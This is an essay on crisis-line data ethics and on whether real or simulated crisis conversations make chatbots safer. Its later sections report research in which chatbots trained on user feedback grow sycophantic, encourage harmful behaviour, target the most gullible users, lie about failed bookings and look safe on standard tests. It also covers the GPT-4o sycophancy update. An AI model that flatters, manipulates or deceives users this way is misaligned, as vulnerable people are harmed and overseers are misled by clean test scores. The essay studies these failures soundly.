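Reierson had also written to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published the 2019 paper on the academic pilot. The journal printed his critique in December 2024 and the replies a month later.

Reierson argued that a link to terms of service doesn't count as consent to research, especially for people in an active crisis. The terms he examined gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose. Some texters were children, who are protected by stricter research rules, and he thought the paper barely addressed them. He also counted himself among the people studied, because every transcript contains a volunteer's words. When he asked in July 2022 whether volunteers had consented to research, the organisation's lawyers didn't reply.

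Trujillo responded that volunteers had to accept policies that disclosed research use, and that these policies were in place before and during the pilot. She also said that Crisis Text Line had never made money from personally identifiable information and had gained nothing financially from Loris. Neither statement addresses Reierson's main objection, which concerned de-identified messages and the intention to profit from them.

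In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) declined to discuss Loris, which they considered outside the scope of their paper. They agreed that the terms could have been simpler but defended the programme, mainly because every project needed approval from an ethics review board. They also noted that such boards often decide that analysing data without identifying details isn't research on human subjects. This weakens their defence, because a board that reaches that conclusion has little reason to ask whether the texters consented.

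They also wrote that nobody on the data advisory board "even knew about" Loris. That seems to be true only of its outside members. The journal's *Correction* (2024) records that Bob Filbin, who chaired the ethics committee as the organisation's chief data scientist, and Shairi Turner, the organisation's chief medical officer, knew of the licence when the paper was submitted. Both co-wrote the paper and the reply. The editors found no intent to deceive and no sign that any author had a financial stake in Loris, but they expanded the paper's conflict-of-interest statement.

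The committee offered only limited protection. It could examine every university's proposal closely, but it had no influence over the most controversial use of the same data, because it did not know about that use and nobody consulted it.

Gunther Eysenbach, the journal's editor, defended the academic programme and treated Loris as a separate matter. He wrote that informed consent is ideal but isn't always possible, and that ethics boards can waive it for de-identified data. For Eysenbach, the important distinction was between non-commercial and commercial use, and he cited research in his journal showing that people generally trust companies with their data less than they trust researchers. He thought the organisation's "cardinal mistake" may have been promising never to share data commercially and then doing so.

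That combines two objections. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the new recipient had been a charity, and EPIC's objection to commercial use would apply whether or not anyone had promised anything. Commercial use is also hard to separate from research, since research can lead to commercial products. Reierson points out that one paper from the academic programme suggested its work could be extended to customer service. A company's motive can also differ from its product's purpose. A business that trained a chatbot to recognise suicidal texters would be commercial, but that use of the messages would be much closer to what the texters wanted than using them to build software for handling complaints.

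### Shout in Britain

Shout, a British text line that uses Crisis Text Line's software, soon faced criticism for non-commercial sharing. *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (The New Daily, February 2022) reported that Shout had given researchers access to more than 10.8 million messages from 271,445 conversations. The conversations took place between February 2018 and April 2020, and some involved children as young as 13.

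The article describes a research project at Imperial College London, not a leak, as "exposed" might suggest. *Listening to mental health crisis needs at scale*, from Shout's parent charity, Mental Health Innovations, explains that the project used language-processing software to understand texters' needs and evaluate the service. These purposes resemble the ones boyd accepted, and Eysenbach's distinction would also permit them. Critics were alarmed that outsiders had access to "entire conversations". People may reasonably mind who can read their words even when nobody profits from them.

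Shout also faced questions about Loris. It told the BBC that it had shared only thoroughly anonymised data with Crisis Text Line, under a strict agreement that let the American organisation use the data to provide and improve the software. It said that none had gone to Loris. Crisis Text Line confirmed this. Even so, people in Britain who texted Shout might have been surprised to learn that an American organisation could use their anonymised conversations to improve its technology.

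The research continued after the criticism. Mental Health Innovations' *Academic partnerships* lists Imperial as a current partner and says the charity is adding other institutions.

### How researchers get access now

Crisis Text Line also continues to work with universities. By January 2025 it held nearly 10 million conversations containing nearly 300 million messages, according to Trujillo. Outside projects need approval from the lead researcher's ethics review board, and since 2023 such a board has also overseen the organisation's own research. Its scrubbing software removes names, addresses, city names, postcodes, phone numbers and social media handles, and its designers made it err on the side of removing too much.

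Recent studies have examined how people used crisis services after Hurricane Ida and after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The organisation also tracks trends itself, and during the first Covid lockdowns in March 2020 it saw more conversations but less suicidal thinking. Findings like these can guide public health work without anyone training a chatbot on the conversations.

If Ruth texted the line today, she would get a link to a privacy policy that opens with a plain summary and mentions research. She would have to accept the policy to use the service. She could text DELETE to ask the line to remove her messages, but Trujillo doesn't describe any way to refuse research beforehand and still talk to a counsellor.

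## Do real crisis conversations make models safer, and could simulated ones do as well?

Crisis Text Line defended its use of texters' messages by saying it would help future texters. A chatbot company can make the same argument about Ruth's message, but the argument depends on whether developers who learn from real crisis conversations build safer models than those who use invented ones. If invented conversations worked as well, the company would have little reason to use hers.

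The evidence that real crisis conversations make models safer is stronger for testing than for training. Real conversations have revealed failures that simpler invented tests missed, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published results that isolate the benefit of training on them.

### Why invented examples may miss people like Ruth

Someone who invents a crisis message knows that it describes a crisis, and may make that obvious to any reader. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the health technology company Verily used language models to write 1,800 messages, because real ones are too sensitive to obtain easily. Half of the messages describe a crisis. Of those, 91% state the danger outright, as in "I want to kill myself", and only about 9% are ambiguous, like Ruth's remark about her sister.

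Real users also make up their own language. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Ash, Slingshot's therapy chatbot. One user had explained a private code that few people writing a test would have thought of, with symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of danger. When the user later sent only the symbols and colours, Slingshot's suicide classifier didn't flag the message, but Ash recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

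Danger can also build up over many messages. If Ruth asked on Thursday how to write a will, the question would look routine to a model that hadn't seen what she wrote on Tuesday. Logs of real use contain sequences like this, including the small talk in between, while invented conversations are often only a few messages long.

Crisis lines' records have the further advantage of containing both the caller's words and an expert's assessment of the danger, which a trained operator makes during the call. Most research on suicide risk uses social media posts or clinical notes instead, according to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), which tested classifiers on calls to a Levantine Arabic helpline.

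However, clinicians and crisis counsellors have listened to many people in danger and can use that experience to write simulated conversations without repeating anyone's words. Language models have also learned from a great deal of public writing about despair. A company that also wants to use private conversations needs evidence that they add something these sources lack.

### OpenAI's improvements

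OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 followed five steps. The company mapped the kinds of harm that could occur, then measured them with tests, user research and data from real conversations. It asked outside experts to review its definitions. After training the model further and changing the product, it measured the harms again. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated or analysed the models' answers, or advised on the approach.

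OpenAI compared the new model with older ones in three ways. The table shows how much less often the new model gave replies that did not meet OpenAI's guidelines or that clinicians considered undesirable.

| Area | Real traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% (sample of 677) |
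| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% (sample of 630) |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 94% | 42% (sample of 507) |

OpenAI reported the automated results as rates of good replies, which the table converts into reductions in bad ones. For severe symptoms, for example, the rate of good replies rose from 27% to 92%. Each automated test used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. In two of the three areas, these tests suggested a bigger improvement than OpenAI estimated for real traffic. The clinicians' figures are lower still, but they come from comparing the new model with a different predecessor.

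The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies. Two people judging replies good or bad by coin toss would agree on half. This disagreement limits what any training data can achieve, because a model can't learn a standard that the experts don't share.

In this work, OpenAI used real conversations to measure the problem and the improvement, and based a set of long test conversations on real-world scenarios. It doesn't specify whether it also trained on distressed users' words. Even if it did, the figures wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from those words rather than from the clinicians' contributions or the new guidelines.

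The safety summaries of May 2026 address danger that builds up over time. In suicide and self-harm cases, OpenAI reported that the rate of safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. The company didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained errors.

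OpenAI got these figures by testing on simulated conversations designed to resemble high-risk cases. It also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries, but again didn't say what training data it used.

### Anthropic's test on real conversations

Anthropic's December 2025 results allow a more direct comparison because the company tested the same models on invented material and on real conversations users had shared through its feedback button.

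| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer test scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The percentages are the share of replies that Anthropic judged appropriate. The older Opus 4.1 scores almost as well as its successors on single messages but far worse on real conversations. A developer who had only the single messages would have seen little to fix.

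Two things other than the realism of the conversations could explain this difference. The three models ranked in the same order in the longer scenarios as in the real conversations, so length may matter more than authenticity. The real conversations were also harder because the models took over partway through, sometimes after poor replies, and a model tends to stay consistent with replies it reads as its own. A similar test for sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed an even larger contrast. Opus 4.5 did very well in simulated conversations but changed course in only 10% of real ones.

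Here, Anthropic used the shared conversations to test its models. Its account of its training doesn't show whether those or similar conversations contributed to the improvement.

### Results from later in 2026

Tests with simulated users can also give different results from tests meant to represent real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced. On self-harm conversations representative of difficult ones in real use, the two models scored about the same, at 93.4% and 93.7%. In extended conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% with the old model to 90.1% with the new one, a statistically significant drop.

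OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the disparity with the simulated results. The simulated users may have behaved unlike real ones, which would be a reason to distrust the simulation. Alternatively, the online trial may have included too few crisis conversations to reveal a decline, in which case the simulation would be worth relying on.

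The same report lists information from users among the sources of training data for GPT-5.6, but doesn't specify whether that includes crisis conversations. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Those conversations also imitated real situations, so the gains show progress on a simulated test.

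Anthropic's results suggest that a developer can greatly improve a model's replies without new training data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in which another Claude model played a user at risk of suicide or self-harm, following a description written by the company's policy experts. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of these conversations when it had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins. It did so in 94% when given the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website. The margins of error were wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, but the difference is larger than both combined.

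Anthropic had used the same remedy in June, when it found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. But instructions can't fully replace training, because a therapy app that runs on Claude doesn't get the website's instructions. Its developer has to write some or depend on what the model does without them.

### A therapy chatbot that learned from real sessions

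Slingshot trained Ash on de-identified psychotherapy data and then on experts' annotations. It also trained a separate suicide classifier on real usage rather than made-up examples. Ash therefore provides some of the most direct evidence about what real conversations can contribute.

On a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 0.4% of Ash's replies, compared with 12–44% for three versions of GPT-5. Some of that difference may come from Ash saying less, even when a question is safe to answer. On questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very low risk, Ash gave a direct answer about 5% of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did.

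Ash also differs from the other models in many ways besides its use of real sessions. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Slingshot, call for research into which parts of such a system, including its training data, produce the difference in results.

Their audit of 20,000 real conversations, all from users who had agreed to share data for research, is more informative. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed and confirmed 80 of them. The classifier had flagged 456 others. Even if all 456 were correct, it found only 85% of the cases that the audit turned up, despite having learned from real usage.

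Ash itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. Slingshot could find the other three, and the classifier's weakness, because it had real conversations to check. This is a strong argument for testing on real conversations, but it is little evidence either way on whether Ash needed them for training.

### Why rare cases call for realistic examples

Most people a suicide classifier screens are not suicidal, so even a low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, suppose a hypothetical classifier caught 90% of those at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

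In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of those users the classifier catches, and *f* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. Catching all 1,500 people at risk would raise that share from 12% to only 13%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 21%.

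So a developer needs realistic examples of harmless messages as much as of dangerous ones. The harmless messages that are difficult to classify come from people who are grieving but not suicidal, joke that an exam is killing them or write crime novels. The harmless half of Verily's dataset consists of health messages about topics such as appointments, insurance, diet and collecting medication. A filter can tell these from a suicide threat without learning to recognise ordinary sadness.

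Verily's filter caught 99.0% of the simulated crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. Nelson and colleagues then tried it on 794 human-written messages about suicide and self-harm from another company's safety dataset. It still caught 98.2% of the crises, but its false alarm rate rose to 14.1%. The table applies these error rates, and those of Slingshot's judge, to the same million users, treating each user as one message or conversation.

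| Source of the error rates | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Verily's filter, simulated messages | 1,485 | About 8,000 | 16% |
| Verily's filter, human-written messages | 1,473 | About 141,000 | 1% |
| Slingshot's judge, real conversations | 1,500 | About 8,400 | 15% |

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that none of the messages in their study, including the human-written ones, came from a real user, and they call for validation on patient data before health services use the filter. The comparison shows how much a filter's performance can depend on the data its developer chose, but not how well this one would perform among patients.

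Slingshot's judge did better on Slingshot's own platform than the table suggests, because more users there were at risk. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. The judge flagged 11 conversations, including all 6, so 55% of its flags were right. With only 6 cases, though, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

A false alarm does little harm if it only brings up a helpline banner, but more if a stranger then reads the conversation or if the flag overrides the user's refusal to let a company train on it.

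### Tests that use nobody's crisis

Several groups have built tests without patient transcripts. The most detailed is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), a set of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages realistically, with imperfect grammar and unstable emotions. The clinicians also approved 6,901 criteria for judging the replies, and had reworded most of these criteria from a language model's drafts. Three language models then scored the replies.

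The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference answers met 98.7%. The typical model rarely said anything harmful, but it failed more than half the time to calm the situation as the clinicians wanted. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out a step such as naming the right service. Most of those replies offered some other route to human help.

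Rein and colleagues also investigated why the models fell short. They showed a model a reply that met a criterion it had failed, without naming the criterion, and asked whether that reply was better than its own. They then named the criterion and asked which reply met it. About 85% of the lost marks came from criteria where the model didn't prefer the reply that met the criterion, but could identify that reply once the criterion was named.

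This weakens the case for training on users' messages. If a model already recognises the danger but differs from clinicians on what to do, it may need clearer standards more than thousands of messages like Ruth's. However, clinicians wrote the messages that the models recognised, and real ones may be harder to recognise. Nearly all of the longer conversations had just three user messages, fixed in advance, so the simulated person couldn't get more upset after a bad reply.

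Other tests cover less of the problem. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 synthetic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Only 19 of the 610 mainly concern suicide or self-harm, while 112 concern mental health around pregnancy and birth. The top five of the 20 models tested were statistically tied. In three leading model families, the newest model scored below its predecessor, which suggests that general progress doesn't automatically improve how models handle these conversations.

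None of this shows that simulated conversations can replace real ones in training. DistressBench isn't licensed as training data, because a model trained on it could score well without becoming more helpful in other conversations. The benchmark can show a developer what to fix, but the developer still has to find training examples elsewhere.

### How simulated conversations differ from real ones

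*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared synthetic conversations with real mental health dialogues. The synthetic ones had a similar structure and revealed a similar breadth of information. But they mentioned clinical matters such as the severity of depression more often than the real ones, mentioned life details less often, and expressed steadier emotions.

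*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in therapy for post-traumatic stress. Synthetic sessions closely matched real ones in structure, such as how often the speakers took turns, but often missed the subtler dynamics between therapist and client.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites that comparison but still argues that clinically validated synthetic data is the only source that meets all its requirements for responsible testing, including privacy and scale. It also proposes adding small samples of de-identified real transcripts, which implies that simulation may miss something.

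Simulated conversations may miss how reluctant people are to admit that they are in danger. In VERA-MH, an open-source safety test, a language model plays the distressed user. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians checked these simulated users and found them mostly realistic. Their level of suicide risk usually matched the test designers' instructions, but their openness about it matched exactly in only a minority of cases. Guarded users are the hardest to recognise as at risk, so test designers need to control how many they include.

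Realism is hard to judge. *VERA-MH* (2026) warns that clinicians may compare simulated chats with the therapy sessions they know, although people tend to be more direct with chatbots. Real conversations from a therapy platform's archive might therefore be a poor guide to how people like Ruth talk to ChatGPT.

Few studies have trained models on synthetic conversations and then tested them on real ones. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) surveys such work in medicine and finds only one study that tested its results on real communication. In that study, reviewers labelled 5,000 medication questions from online forums by whether they signalled a serious risk. Few did, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write more that did. Adding these to the training data raised one classifier's macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false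 alarms across both categories, from 0.78 to 0.85.

Adding simulated examples to real ones therefore helped with rare cases. That is encouraging for suicide risk, which is also rare, but a question about medicines is usually much plainer than a message like Ruth's.

An experiment on speech recognition shows how misleading a purely synthetic test can be. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a model trained on synthetic children's speech got 2.1% of words wrong on a synthetic test and 16.4% wrong on recordings of real children. A model trained on real recordings got 8.8% wrong on the same real test. Adding real recordings to the synthetic training data reduced errors on real speech to 9.2% but barely changed the error rate on the synthetic test. The same experimental design would suit crisis conversations well, though they are a different kind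 of data.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A developer could start with five copies of one model and leave the first unchanged. It would train each of the others on the same number of crisis conversations from a different source:

- real conversations from users who had agreed to this use
- conversations that clinicians wrote
- conversations that language models wrote
- a mixture of many simulated conversations and a few real ones

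The same clinicians would write the ideal replies for all four sets, so that only the users' messages differed. The developer would then test all five copies on new conversations, both simulated and real, from people whose messages were in none of the training sets. Clinicians who didn't know which copy had written each reply would judge whether it recognised the danger, responded well and avoided treating ordinary sadness as an emergency.

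If the copy trained on real conversations clearly did best on the real test, the case for using them would be much stronger. If the mixture did equally well, a company could rely on a modest number of volunteers instead of training on everyone's conversations by default. If the clinicians' invented conversations worked just as well, the safety argument for training on real ones would largely disappear. Developers would still need some real conversations to make this comparison.

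The test would need roughly 680 at-risk people for each model to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, a model that recognises 90% of people at risk from one that recognises 85%. At ChatGPT's reported rate of explicit suicidal planning or intent, a random sample would need about 450,000 users to include 680 such people. Testing every model on the same conversations would reduce the number of people needed. Researchers could also use classifiers to find likely cases, but they would have to check a random sample of the rest, as Slingshot did, or they would leave out the people the classifiers miss.

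Volunteers might also differ from other users. Stamatis and colleagues caution that users who agreed to share their data may have been more trusting, or more or less distressed, than those who didn't. The experiment would still measure only the quality of replies. Researchers would have to follow users afterwards to find out whether better replies kept anyone safer, and none of these tests did that.

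## How can learning from distressed users' feedback harm them?

When Ruth writes that her sister would be better off without her, she shows a developer how someone in danger may talk. Her message is useful however unwell she is, because a clinician can decide separately what a good reply would have been. When she presses thumbs-up under the chatbot's reply, she tells the developer that she liked it, but that is useful only if what she likes at 2.40 in the morning is also good for her.

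A model that learns from Ruth's thumbs-up may give replies like the one she rated to other people who write similar things, and to Ruth herself if she comes back. Training on the thumbs-up may therefore be less innocent than it seems, even though it reveals much less about her than her message does.

A distressed user can provide feedback without clicking anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, lists other signals a company could use, including whether a user keeps talking, the tone of her next message and whether she returns the next day. But someone who can't sleep may keep typing even if the replies aren't helping.

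### How a preference becomes a reward

RLHF turns people's preferences into numbers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to explain why this training can make chatbots more inclined to tell users what they want to hear:

*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)]))

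Here *x* is the conversation so far, *a* and *b* are two possible replies, and *P* is the probability that a rater prefers *a*. The reward, *r*, is the score the reward model gives a reply in that conversation, and exp is the exponential function. *P* depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted split among raters is even, and it becomes more lopsided as the difference grows. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

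Suppose one reply only tells Ruth that her feelings make complete sense, while another comforts her and also asks whether she is thinking of ending her life. If 80% of distressed users (an invented figure) prefer the first reply, its reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward model learns how strongly users prefer that reply, but not why.

The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise:

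E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the chatbot in training, or more exactly the probability it gives each possible reply *y*, and π₀ stands for the chatbot before this training. E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average reward of π's replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero if they are identical. It acts as a penalty that makes the chatbot less likely to lose what it learned earlier as training raises its reward. A larger β here means a weaker penalty, so training favours reward more strongly. Many other papers use β for the strength of the penalty.

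The best possible solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(β*r*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two possible replies and a gap of ln 4, training multiplies the odds of the validating reply by 4 to the power β:

| Validating replies before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
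| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |

With β at 2, a chatbot that initially gave each reply half the time gives the validating reply 94% of the time, although one user in five preferred the other reply. A chatbot that almost never gives the validating reply changes little at first, as the bottom row shows. But developers train models repeatedly, and three rounds at β = 1, each starting from the model the last round produced, have the same effect as one round at β = 3.

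Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They compared 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore also make a model more honest, depending on what the raters rewarded.

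They also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who believes the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. They didn't test this, but Ruth is the kind of rater they describe.

### Is distress the problem?

The 80% in the example may be too high or too low, and none of the studies here measured whether distressed users like validation more than other people do. Most people seem to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a conflict and an AI's reply to it, and in the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more, but were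 less willing to repair the relationship (by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second). Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the effect.

The researchers deliberately chose fairly low-stakes conflicts. If the same preference exists in a crisis, a bad reply could do more harm. Feeling too sure of being right may lead someone to put off an apology, but a person with a growing delusion may stop taking medication.

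But sometimes a distressed person prefers the reply that is better for her. Ruth may prefer a warm reply because she needs warmth, and dislike a careful one because it reads like a leaflet. Anthropic found that training its Haiku 4.5 model to push back more made it better at correcting course in conversations that might have turned sycophantic, but that users could find the pushback excessive. A user's rating reflects both how well the reply meets her needs and her wish to hear something soothing, and the developer can't separate the two from a thumbs-up alone.

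### An experiment on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how repeated training on users' ratings could change a chatbot, using language models in place of real users. In one of four settings, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they were tempted to do, such as abusing drugs, and gave positive ratings when it encouraged them to do it.

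The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been trained for safety. Users normally rate one reply at a time instead of comparing two, so the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual examples marked good or bad. After each round, they collected ratings of the new model's replies and trained it again. The chatbot had almost never encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting at first, but it began to within a few rounds.

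Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users more sensible, so that as few as 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward depends on the conversation, *x*, so a model that can tell two groups apart can learn a different reward for each. This may be why the majority's good judgement didn't protect the rest. The researchers saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share of users who rewarded encouragement shrank, but people who openly show suicidal intent make up far less than 2% of ChatGPT's users.

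Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released it.

The researchers also had another language model remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In a ticket-booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

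These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The models were small, and the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Real people don't divide neatly into gullible and independent, and the same person may be both within a week.

### What real users' ratings have done

Han and colleagues tested the idea on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train chatbots, which they tested on randomly chosen users. With the most weight on hearts, users gave 28% more of them, but the average helpfulness score fell by 16% and safety also got worse. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where distressed users are probably more common than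 in practical requests such as recipes.

The chatbot had become more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye, since people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This matters for someone like Ruth, whose risk becomes clear only if the chatbot asks about it. But training on hearts doesn't always favor bad answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a reply that offered an unhappy user sources of support above one that only asked what was wrong.

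The reward model also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. Filtering its training data made only a marginal difference. Meta later used such signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes models that predict users' thumbs-ups as unsuitable for use as a direct reward, partly because they reproduced sycophancy. The team still used these models to help choose which replies the chatbot would learn from.

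The evidence closest to Ruth's situation comes from conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could lead users towards false beliefs, or towards judgements and actions that weren't really their own. Severe cases were rare: fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these outcomes.

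The ratings were different when harm seemed to have already happened. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Users who had acted on its advice or moral judgments, many of whom expressed regret, gave far fewer. So ratings can reveal harm that users notice, but they are a poor guide to delusion, because a person who recognised a delusion would already be starting to doubt it.

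Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement. Selecting replies by the reward model's scores didn't make this behaviour much more or less common. Flawed ratings therefore don't necessarily produce an equally flawed reward model, although this one offered little protection. The users' ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

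### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the update endorsed harmful statements.

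The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI presented the ratings as one likely cause among several and called its account an early assessment. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, simplifies this a little too much when it reports that the company attributed the problem to overtraining on thumbs ratings.

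Users' approval affected the decision to launch as well as the training. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the people who tried it in a small public trial liked it, and OpenAI launched it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by the share of thumbs-ups. If a model has learned to please people who rate it, asking similar people to rate it again is unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

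The company promised to add one, to give its testers' impressions more weight, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when trials look good. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

Neither post shows that distressed users' ratings specifically caused the change, or that the update harmed any particular person. Court filings and press reports may allege that a chatbot reinforced someone's delusions, but proving that would not by itself show that users' ratings caused the chatbot's behaviour.

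### Asking experts instead

The most obvious remedy is to have clinicians rate the replies, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do to some extent. A clinician rating a reply doesn't need comforting and can prefer one that asks an awkward question. Another advantage, as Williams and colleagues point out, is that a chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person.

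Adding a few expert ratings to a large pool wouldn't be enough to remove the higher reward for validating replies. Suppose distressed users chose the validating reply 80% of the time and clinicians chose it only 10% of the time. Clinicians would have to supply about 43% of the ratings on that choice before both replies earned equal reward. A company could count only clinicians' ratings in crisis conversations, but it would first have to find those conversations and let clinicians read them.

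Clinicians also disagree with each other, as they did on roughly a quarter of the replies in OpenAI's study, and they aren't the ones affected by the reply. If Ruth has seen the same helpline number five times and closes the app when it appears a sixth time, she knows something about that reply that an expert might miss.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of replacing the raters. The developer would subtract a penalty from the reward for any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such replies more common. In the example, it would be 1.39 if the validating reply counted as agreement. They prove that this is the smallest change that works in their idealised version of RLHF, but they didn't try it in training. The method needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, but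 Ruth's belief that she is a burden appears only in a half-finished thought about her sister. The penalty also wouldn't make the chatbot agree with false beliefs less often than it did before training.

### Waiting for the outcome

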